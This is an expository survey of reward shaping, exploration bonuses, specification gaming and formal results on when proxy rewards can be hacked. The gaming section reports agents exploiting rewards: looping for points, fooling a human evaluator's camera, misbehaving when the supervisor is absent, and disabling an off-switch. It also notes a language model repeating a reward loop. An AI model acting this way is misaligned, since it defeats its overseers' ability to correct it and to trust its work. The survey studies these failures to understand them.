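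The agent's value estimates include distant bonuses, so in principle they could still lead it west. But a neural network may forget the value of places the agent has not visited recently, as *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains. Discounting also shrinks distant bonuses. Even if the agent sets out for the frontier, its exploratory actions can throw it off course. If it takes a random action on 5% of steps, its chance of following a 100-step route without a random action is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. *Go-Explore* calls this problem derailment and avoids it by exploring only after the agent has returned to the frontier.

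*First return, then explore* hypothesizes that earlier methods stalled because of detachment and derailment. The high scores of its own method support that hypothesis, although the method also differs from bonus-based agents in other ways. Ali Taïga and colleagues found similar signs of stalling when they extended training to a billion frames. Scores in most hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They suggest that the bonuses may have collapsed, leaving the agents with little to guide them.

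### Keeping exploration separate from the task

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses an episodic bonus to keep the agent exploring. The agent stores features of the states it visits in the current episode and earns the bonus for reaching states unlike any of them. A multiplier between 1 and 5, which depends on the RND error, scales this bonus. Once a room is familiar, the multiplier falls to 1 but the episodic bonus remains, so the agent still has a reason to cross familiar rooms on its way to new ones.

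The agent learns a family of policies with different values of β, including zero, to stop this lasting bonus from distorting the final behaviour. The exploring policies supply experience, and the policy with β = 0 learns from that experience using only the task reward. The agent averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents had not scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

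Its successor, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), uses separate networks to estimate task returns and bonus returns. It also learns which of its policies to run, based on their recent scores. It was the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark in all 57 games of a common Atari test set. This took nearly 80 billion frames, about 400 times as many as in the main experiments of Ali Taïga and colleagues.

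Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight automatically. Their agent maximises task reward plus bonus, subject to the constraint that it must do as well on the task as a policy trained only for task reward. The standard way to enforce such a constraint is to introduce a multiplier, α, and train on

(1 + α) · task reward + bonus

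If the exploring policy falls behind the task-only policy, α rises. At α = 9, the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to the task reward as it does at α = 0. If exploring does not reduce the task reward, α falls and the bonus counts for more again. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. However, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that the method needs additional networks and does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

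A designer can also leave the reward alone and apply the bonus only when the agent chooses an action. The agent in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* learns Q from the task reward and takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + b(s, a)

A bonus in the reward raises an action's value only after the agent has tried that action, whereas b can be high for an action the agent has never tried. To compute b, the program creates several fixed random functions f(s, a) and trains a network f̂ to match each one. The bonus b is the largest of the errors |f̂ − f|.

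If each network simply copied its function's output, as the RND predictor does, its error could disappear before the agent had explored what lies beyond the current state. Each network therefore learns f as a value function, from the artificial reward

f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′)

Summed along a run, these rewards telescope to f(s, a), which is what the network should eventually predict. Until it does, errors about later states also affect the estimate for the current one, so the agent has a reason to head for places it knows little about. The rewards are potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, used to create a learning problem with a known answer. The bonus should shrink to zero as the networks learn, though this isn't guaranteed for neural networks in general. The method beat RND in several small exploration tasks, but its Atari results were mixed.

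### Paying the bonus back

Potential-based shaping suggests a stricter repair. Forbes and colleagues observed that any series of bonuses is already almost in potential form. Let U_t be the discounted total of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

This is the shaping formula with a potential of −U_t. The program does not need to know U_t, because the bonus is already the difference. The only problem is that the terms do not cancel at the end of the episode. The agent therefore receives its bonuses as usual, and all of them are subtracted from its reward on the last step.

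Each bonus works like a loan with interest, since the repayment has to make up for discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. On the fourth step it repays

1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9 ≈ 3.72

Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the deductions that offset them total the same amount. At any point in the episode, future bonuses and their deductions cancel. Only the deductions still due for earlier bonuses remain, and the agent's next action cannot change them. The best policy therefore stays the same, provided that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions.

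If the bonuses cancel out whatever the agent does, an agent that had learned this would have no reason to seek them out. Forbes and colleagues rely on the agent not learning this too early. The bonuses arrive immediately, but the deduction that cancels them comes at the end of the episode, where it is hard to connect with the actions that caused it. The agent follows the bonuses while it is learning and is supposed to stop following them later.

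Subtracting all the bonuses at the end of an episode can also teach the agent to avoid finishing the task. In DoorKey, a successful episode ends when the agent enters the goal, so the step that completes the task carries the largest penalty. Forbes and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the average bonus from every bonus, so that the amount subtracted at the end averages about zero. The table shows how many training steps the agents needed to learn the task and, in brackets, how many steps they took per episode afterwards.

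| Bonus in DoorKey | Weight 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Weight 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million (35.9) | never learned |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million (37.3) | 6.07 million (62.0) |
| Repaid | 2.29 million (37.1) | never learned |
| Repaid, average subtracted | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.26 million (51.2) |

With the average subtracted, a bonus that was later taken back still made the agent explore. This version helped most at the larger weight, where the ordinary bonus distorted the task most. At the smaller weight, the agent learned faster with the ordinary bonus but took slightly longer routes. The statistical tests appear to compare episodes rather than repeated training runs, so the differences in learning speed may be partly due to chance.

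The final penalty that cancels the earlier bonuses can also become unmanageably large. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps and about 540 million after 2,000. When Forbes and colleagues tried the method with RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long, the final penalties became enormous and the agents never scored a point. They ran each version only once, but given how fast the penalty grows, there is little doubt that it caused the failure.

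Earlier repayment avoids the explosion. Forbes and colleagues proved that the agent can repay each bonus at any later step, or in instalments, without changing the best policy. Immediate repayment would cancel the bonus completely. With a delay of one step, the agent receives

F_t − F_{t−1}/γ

This is ordinary potential-based shaping, with a state's potential equal to its novelty bonus divided by γ. The agent gains reward when it moves to a less familiar state and loses reward when it moves back. Forbes and colleagues got their best results in *Montezuma's Revenge* with a one-step delay, but those agents still scored significantly lower than agents with plain RND.

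Phasing the bonus out also failed. Forbes and colleagues reduced its weight to zero by halfway through training, following the method that Behboudian and colleagues had proposed for advice. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The task reward alone was apparently not enough to sustain what the agents had learned.

### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

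Policy invariance does not require offsetting every bonus. A bonus does no harm if it makes an optimal action look even better, or if it makes a suboptimal action look better but still worse than the optimal one. Forbes and colleagues' method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), therefore adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions look optimal.

The agent keeps separate estimates of task value and bonus value. Suppose that in some state its current policy averages a task value of 10 and a bonus value of 2, for a total of 12. One action has a task value of only 9 but earns an immediate bonus of 3 and a discounted future bonus of 2. Its total of 14 is above average even though its task value is below average. The program therefore cuts the immediate bonus by slightly more than 2, which brings the total just below 12. If the immediate bonus had been 0.5, the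 total would have been 11.5 and the program would have left the bonus unchanged. When an action's task value is at least average but its total is below average, the program raises the bonus instead.

The proof that this preserves the best policy assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the learner does not settle on a policy that a small change would improve. Neural networks estimate values poorly early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that introduces the corrections gradually. With 20 runs of each, its final scores were higher than those of plain RND (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence because they tested three versions, and the result would not remain significant after correcting for three comparisons. The gradual version's advantage over the earlier repairs was much clearer. The scale of the bonus may cause part of the remaining difficulty, since a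 version that started with half the usual weight learned faster.

### What the task reward already teaches

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found that how useful an exploration bonus is depends on whether the agent can learn what it needs from the task reward, not on how rare that reward is.

In their main test, the agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent it back to the start, but the path stayed the same throughout each episode, so the agent could learn it by trial and error and remember it. They tried two episodic bonuses. E3B rewards the agent on every step according to how much its current observation differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD rewards it for moving to an observation with a higher RND error than the previous one. NovelD's bonus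 resembles the bonus for improvement that kept the bicycle circling, but the agent can earn it only on its first visit to an observation in each episode, so it can't keep collecting the bonus by circling.

The table gives average success rates over ten runs for agents using RetNet, one of the networks with the best memory in this test.

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
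| Reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Small reward for re-entering known cells | 7% | 55% | 53% |
| Small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |

The agent learned the path from frequent rewards for progress, and adding the E3B exploration bonus then made it perform worse. It learned nothing useful from equally frequent rewards for re-entering known cells, so it needed an exploration bonus as much as it did when rewarded only for success.

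The penalty left the best policy unchanged, because an agent that knew the path would never incur it. But an agent that did not know the path could avoid the penalty by staying on cells it knew to be safe until time ran out, and every agent without a bonus learned to do this. Adding either bonus stopped this behavior. E3B's bonus per step was about 2.6 times the penalty, but NovelD's was only about 0.3 times the penalty, so the bonus did not have to be larger than the penalty to work.

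Exploration also helped only when the agent could remember what it found. When agents were rewarded only for success, E3B raised the success rate from 14% to only 18% for those using a GRU, a common network that had weaker memory in this test. Agents with no memory fell from 6% to almost zero. In another task, where the agent had to find and remember a single clue, E3B raised the GRU agent's success rate from 50%, the level of guessing, to 92%. A third task showed the agent a fixed sequence of symbols to repeat in reverse. Neither bonus made a meaningful difference there, because exploring could not reveal anything new.

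## How misspecified rewards were exploited: cases grouped by the error

Designers add shaping rewards and exploration bonuses on purpose, but a misspecified reward is more often a mistake, which the designer may notice only when watching the trained agent. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They point out that such behaviour is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the agent found a way to earn reward, but a failure for someone who wanted the task done.

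### Rewards the agent can collect again

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The intended task was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

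The bicycle and the boat in CoastRunners circled for much the same reason, but the mistakes behind their rewards were different. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat game's targets as a shaping reward, but by OpenAI's account the researchers added nothing to the game. They used its existing score as a proxy for finishing, and that score didn't directly reward progress around the course. Potential-based shaping would not have been enough, because the agent would still have needed a reward for finishing.

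Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found similar loops when they trained Rainbow and an improved version on 61 Atari games. In *Bank Heist*, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until time ran out. Very similar loops appeared in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*. Episodes ended early only after five minutes without reward, so a small, regular bonus was enough to keep one going for up to 100 hours.

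The loop in *Bank Heist* scored badly, unlike the boat's. The agent kept repeating it because it had found nothing better, so this was partly a failure of exploration. Reward clipping may have contributed too, since limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 made a small bonus count as much as a large prize. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that clipping also worsened the agent's play in *Kangaroo*, where it collected easy points on the first level and never tried to reach the second.

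*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) recreates the *CoastRunners* problem as a boat race, one of a set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward function that the agent trains on and a hidden performance function that represents the true reward. In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a small track as many times as it can in 100 steps. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point every step. The performance function is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

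An agent that steps on and off one arrow tile earns 3 on every second step, for a total of 150 − 100 = 50. An agent that sails around the track earns the same, so the reward favours neither behaviour. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, a relative of A3C, and both learned to go back and forth, perhaps because a two-cell loop is easier to find than a full lap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) saw GPT-5-mini go back and forth in the same way without any training on the task.

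Leike and colleagues suggest that the fault can be understood as the reward not being potential-based. But without discounting, a potential-based reward would add up to zero over a lap. A better repair is to reuse the penalty from the four-state example and subtract 3 whenever the agent steps backward off an arrow tile. The agent then loses 2 per round trip by going back and forth, and still earns as much as before for a lap.

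### Measurements that stand in for the goal

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Agents rewarded only for stacking never learned the full task when both bricks started on the table, so they added rewards for reaching and grasping the first brick. In the published version, the brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, because they reasoned that only an arm holding the brick could put it there.

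While designing the grasping reward, Popov and colleagues measured the brick's position from the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised that face and earned the reward with much less effort than picking the brick up. Popov and colleagues report this in part of one sentence, with a video, and don't say how many agents did it. Krakovna and colleagues present the height of the face as the reward for the whole stacking task, but Popov and colleagues describe the error only in the grasping reward.

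The same sentence mentions two more failures. Some agents grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others held on to the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published reward values, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or at most 37.5 over a 150-step episode, while agents that stacked reliably earned more than 100. So the best policy is to stack, but an agent that has never stacked a brick has experienced only the loss of reward from letting go.

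Clipping can also make a good reward misspecified. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in *Bowling*, the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. Ten strikes in a row bring one reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Knocking down pins one at a time brings many small rewards, which clipping does not change, so the agent earned more clipped reward by playing for a lower game score.

Four of the other test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* have rewards that leave out or mismeasure something the designer wants:

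| Intended task | Flaw in the reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Water tomato plants, which dry out at random | It counts the plants that look watered to the agent | Both put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered |
| Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden tile | The penalty of 30 applies only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
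| Reach a goal without pushing a box where the agent can't move it back | It has no penalty for moving the box | Both ignored where the box ended up |
| Reach a goal without interfering with an off-switch | An agent that someone switches off misses the goal reward | A2C disabled the switch, but Rainbow did not |

Leike and colleagues ran each agent 20 times for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. They consider the failures unsurprising, since neither algorithm can detect that its reward is wrong. The experiments show what a standard learner does with a known flaw, but because the flaws were deliberate, they don't show how often designers make such mistakes.

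### The sign of the reward per step

Many designers add a small constant to the reward at every step to encourage the agent to survive or to finish quickly. In a task that can end early, this constant can determine the agent's behavior.

Suppose each step earns 0.1, the step into the goal earns 5 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. An agent next to the goal gets 5 for stepping in, but staying outside forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the best policy never enters the goal. To change that, the designer would have to raise the goal reward above 10 or lower the reward per step below 0.05. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this survival bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

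Termination bias is the opposite. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 instead, and the agent needs 20 such steps before the final step into the goal. After discounting, the steps contribute about −18.2 and the goal about 4.1, so the direct route is worth −14.1. If there is a pit beside the starting point, an agent that jumps in immediately receives only −1. Jumping in is the best policy unless dying carries a further penalty of more than about 13, or the goal is worth more than about 21.

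Neither bias would arise if the constant continued after the end of the episode, because every policy's return would then change by the same amount, +10 in the first example and −100 in the second. But most programs stop giving rewards when the episode ends, which amounts to a reward of zero from then on. This is worse than the 0.1 per step in the first example and better than the −1 per step in the second.

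An agent that can't end the game may avoid penalties by not playing. In *Tennis* and *Pitfall!*, random play loses far more points than it wins. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learn to do nothing in such games, and in *Tennis* they don't serve. The game's score is a good reward here, but doing nothing earns more than almost anything the agent has tried.

### The same bias in imitation learning

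Imitation learning might seem to avoid these problems, because the agent copies an expert and nobody has to describe the task in a reward function. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs D, the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent trains on a reward that rises with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the two usual formulas each have a fixed sign:

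−ln(1 − D) is never negative, and ln D is never positive.

The first formula therefore gives a survival bonus and the second a penalty per step, whatever the expert did.

In the example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal. Suppose the agent does the same but first makes one round trip between the two states. Moving from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so that move gets D = 0.

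With the positive formula, the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the route with the detour is worth 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert would never do, but the lowest reward it can give is zero. The expert's route is worth more only if γ is below about 0.73.

Jena and colleagues show that a perfect discriminator would not solve the problem. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for every expert action and 0 for every other action. An agent one step from the goal can either finish for a reward of 1 or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.618 and is almost 50 at γ = 0.99.

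A biased formula can also make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward on each step and learned nothing about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than agents that copied the expert's actions directly. Staying upright was most of what it needed to learn. Jena and colleagues found that the negative formula, also with D fixed at 0.5, taught agents in simple grid worlds to reach the goal, since that was the only way to stop the penalties.

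The positive formula failed completely when Kostrikov and colleagues used it to train a simulated robot arm to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. They fixed this by treating the end of an episode as an extra state that the agent never leaves. The discriminator learned a reward for that state, so the reward after an episode ended no longer had to be zero. The arm then quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

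This remedy doesn't distinguish between good and bad endings. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Every door leads to the same final state, so an agent can collect the learned reward for finishing by opening the wrong one. In worlds like this, agents trained with either the negative formula or the team's version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method converged to poor policies. A formula that can take either sign, ln D − ln(1 − D), did better, though each average covers only three runs.

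Kostrikov and colleagues had criticised the same formula. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's actions, so most rewards are negative, and the agent may learn to end its episodes early. This objection applies mainly to tasks such as Hopper, where the agent has to survive. Jena and colleagues tested tasks with a goal to reach, so both findings can be right, but a designer has to know which kind of task the agent faces.

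### Faults in the simulator

A reward that suits the environment its designer imagined can still go wrong in the simulator. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation with movable boxes and ramps. On each step after a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The researchers hoped that competition would teach the agents skills that also matter to humans, such as using tools.

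The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it took the box along. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

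The surfing seekers found the hiders, as the reward was meant to encourage, so the trick counts as reward hacking only if the true reward includes physically plausible movement. Other exploits were less ambiguous. Some hiders fled the play area behind boxes, and the researchers used a penalty of 10 to discourage agents from leaving. Packt Hub, a technology news site, summarises two more exploits from OpenAI's announcement: hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the correct angle.

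Krakovna and colleagues add the case of a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Their source is a 2019 video by Code Bullet, so this case is best treated as an anecdote. They argue that such cases also matter outside simulators, because the underlying problem is a false assumption about how the world works. For example, the designer of a traffic system may assume that its software has no security flaws.

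Simulated evolution has the same weakness because it keeps whichever candidates score highest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects the experiences of Lehman, Clune and dozens of other researchers, including cases where evolved organisms exposed unrecognised bugs in the researchers' code. These are anecdotes too, but they are first-hand and fact-checked.

Some faults penalise good play instead. In *Asterix*, Toromanoff and colleagues found the same score rollover at one million points as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but its recorded scores jumped between zero and a million, so a weaker agent could have appeared better.

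### A learned reward that the agent can fool

A designer can also train a network to predict which behaviour people will approve of, and use its predictions as the reward. Judging whether a robot has grasped an object is often easier than defining a grasp, but people can judge only what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case from work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and from that single viewpoint the human evaluator thought it was holding the object. The learned reward then favoured hovering, which is easier than grasping.

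The human judgements were mistaken here, so a network that predicted them perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Even when the judgements are sound, a network can wrongly give high rewards to situations unlike any it has seen. Clark and Amodei warned of this in 2016. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct an agent that exploits such errors. For the hovering hand, the evaluators would also have needed a way to tell hovering from grasping, such as a second camera.

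### How common such cases are

Krakovna maintains a public list of specification gaming examples, compiled from earlier collections and cases sent in by other researchers. It had about 60 entries by April 2020. The examples involve many algorithms and kinds of task. Individual loopholes look obvious once someone has found them, but a long list makes it harder to believe that a careful designer would have caught them all.

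The list can't show how often rewards fail, because nobody knows how many reward functions researchers tried without trouble. It is also biased toward funny or surprising failures, which people remember and submit, and is unlikely to include a robot that merely performs a little worse because of a bad reward. But many failures go unpublished. Popov and colleagues mentioned three in one sentence because they had already fixed their reward, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that researchers tend to share such stories only among themselves.

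A better estimate requires a fixed set of tasks that researchers chose before they knew the results. The Atari experiments come closest to this. Toromanoff and colleagues name five games out of 61, or about 8%, in which their agents got stuck in a loop of small rewards. The true number may be higher, because they mention these games while discussing possible reasons for low scores and don't describe a systematic search for loops. The figure also applies only to Rainbow-type agents with clipped rewards. It is weak evidence about rewards that a researcher writes for a new robot, because professional game designers wrote and tested the Atari scoring systems for human players.

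## When a proxy reward can be hacked: the formal results

A designer can't determine from a list of past exploits whether a new proxy reward is safe to train on. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues studied when an agent could gain proxy reward while losing true reward. They found that this is possible under almost any proxy, though their standard of safety is very strict.

### Reversed rankings

Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its value under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

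J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the value under the first and lowers it under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. A tie under either reward function doesn't count as a reversal. Whether two reward functions are hackable can depend on the environment and on which policies the agent could adopt.

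Since training often falls short of the best policy, Skalse and colleagues consider every pair of policies that it might move between.

Consider a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). A proxy that rewards only a clean attic, (1, 0, 0), is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

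A proxy of (1, 1, 0) is unhackable. If one choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another, it includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom. The other choice can offset only one room, by including the kitchen, so its true reward can equal the first choice's but not exceed it.

A proxy that rewards every room but gets the amounts wrong may also be hackable or unhackable. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy is (1, 1, 1), which just counts rooms. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so the proxy never reverses a ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, and the same proxy is hackable.

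An unhackable proxy can still be a bad one. Under (1, 1, 0), the robot gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward function, because it ranks all policies equally, but an agent can learn nothing from it.

### Why random policies change the answer

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. Now suppose the house has only an attic and a kitchen, which the owner values equally, and the robot cleans the attic with probability x and the kitchen with probability y. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy value is x and the true value is x + y.

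Every policy is now a point in a square, and the four policies without randomness are its corners. The proxy and true rewards never rank two corners in opposite orders, so the proxy cannot be hacked if the robot is limited to these four policies. It can be hacked once the robot can randomise, because moving from the centre, (0.5, 0.5), to (0.6, 0.3) raises the proxy value from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.9.

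Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only in these cases:

- They are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.
- At least one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

To see why, we can draw an arrow on the square for each reward function, pointing in the direction in which value rises fastest. The proxy's arrow points right, and the true reward's arrow points diagonally up and to the right. Because value is linear, each arrow is the same everywhere on the square. If two arrows point in different directions, some direction is uphill for one and downhill for the other. Here, one such direction is down and to the right, with more movement down than right. A short step that way from any point inside the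 square reaches a policy with higher proxy value but lower true value. Such a reversal can be avoided only if the arrows point in the same direction or one of them has zero length.

In a general environment, visit counts take the place of x and y. A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, so the argument about arrows still works if the policies' visit counts fill a solid region. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for the policies that give every action a positive probability. Dividing an action's visit count by the total for its state gives the action's probability, so different policies of this kind have different visit counts. A theorem from topology then implies that a small solid patch of these policies corresponds to a small solid patch of visit counts.

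The proof requires only a small region of policy space, so the theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the optimum, or only policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in each state.

Rounding a reward can fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent is at the middle of three positions, whose true rewards are 10, 4 and 1, and the proxy rounds these to 1, 1 and 0. The proxy favors staying put, which earns 1, over an even gamble between the two outer positions, which earns 0.5 on average. But the gamble has the higher true reward, averaging 5.5 compared with 4 for staying put.

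*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof of the theorem by comparing how the two values change as action probabilities change. This proof doesn't need value to be linear, so it also covers agents that train with the right reward in an inaccurate simulator. Unless the simulator and the real environment rank all policies identically, or all policies are equally good in one of them, some change of policy raises value in the simulator but lowers it in the real environment.

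### Finite sets of policies and simplifications

The proof relies on taking short steps in every direction, which is impossible in a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. These policies correspond to separate points, like the corners of the square, so a proxy's arrow can turn somewhat before it reverses the ranking of any two.

Suppose the proxy's arrow starts on top of the true reward's diagonal arrow and turns slowly to the right. When it points straight right, cleaning both rooms ties with cleaning only the attic. If it turns further, cleaning only the attic scores higher, which reverses the true reward's ranking. A ranking always passes through a tie before it reverses, so a designer could stop at the tie and have an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

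Skalse and colleagues gave a proof that such a proxy exists for every finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this condition is slightly too weak, because the proof fails if all the visit counts lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, every proxy either ranks them correctly and is equivalent to the true reward, ranks them the wrong way round and is hackable, or ranks them equally and is trivial.

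A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable proxy. It may turn a difference in true value into a tie, but it may not reverse a ranking or break a tie. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2) because it only makes choices with different true values tie. If the true reward is (1, 1, 1), the owner values the attic and the kitchen equally, so the proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification because it ranks the attic above the kitchen.

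There may be little room to simplify a reward function. Skalse and colleagues analyzed an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. A reward function can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. In each of those 12, exactly one pair of policies can be given equal value without making the reward trivial, meaning that it values all four policies equally.

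These results show that safe proxies exist, but they don't help much in finding one, because turning the arrow until the first tie requires knowing the true reward. Most of the agents described so far also act at random during training, so a guarantee limited to deterministic policies doesn't cover everything they do.

### Which rewards rank policies identically

Potential-based shaping falls under the theorem's first exception because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. In the space of visit counts, it changes the reward vector only along directions in which policies do not differ.

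Skalse and Abate identified every change that preserves the ranking in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one can turn into the other through some combination of three changes:

- potential-based shaping
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- S′-redistribution, which changes how the reward for an action depends on the next state, s′, without changing its average

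For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 4 for reaching the first and 0 for reaching the second has the same average as a reward of 2 for reaching either, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's value.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much behaviour can reveal about the reward function, even with unlimited data. An optimal agent reveals which actions are best in each state, but not how the others compare. It behaves the same whether three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 0 and 9. Someone who trained a new agent on the wrong values might not notice unless the agent fell short of the optimum.

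An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than one that makes none. Suppose it chooses actions by the softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values. If it picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, their values differ by about 1, and if it does so 95% of the time, they differ by about 3. The agent's behaviour then determines its reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which affects the ranking of policies. This holds only if the agent's mistakes follow the softmax rule, and people's mistakes rarely follow it exactly.

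No amount of this behaviour can distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it, but this ambiguity is harmless in any environment. S′-redistribution is more dangerous if the environment changes. If the action in the earlier example now always leads to the first state, one version of the reward gives 4 and the other gives 2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, the average reward under an inferred reward function could take any value. This problem does not arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

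### Proxies that leave something out

The hackability theorem guarantees that a reversal exists but not that training will lead to one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm.

In their model, a robot changes the state of the world, which is described by several quantities that a person values. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so the robot must trade some quantities off against others. The proxy reward increases with some of the quantities and leaves out at least one. The robot makes the proxy as high as possible.

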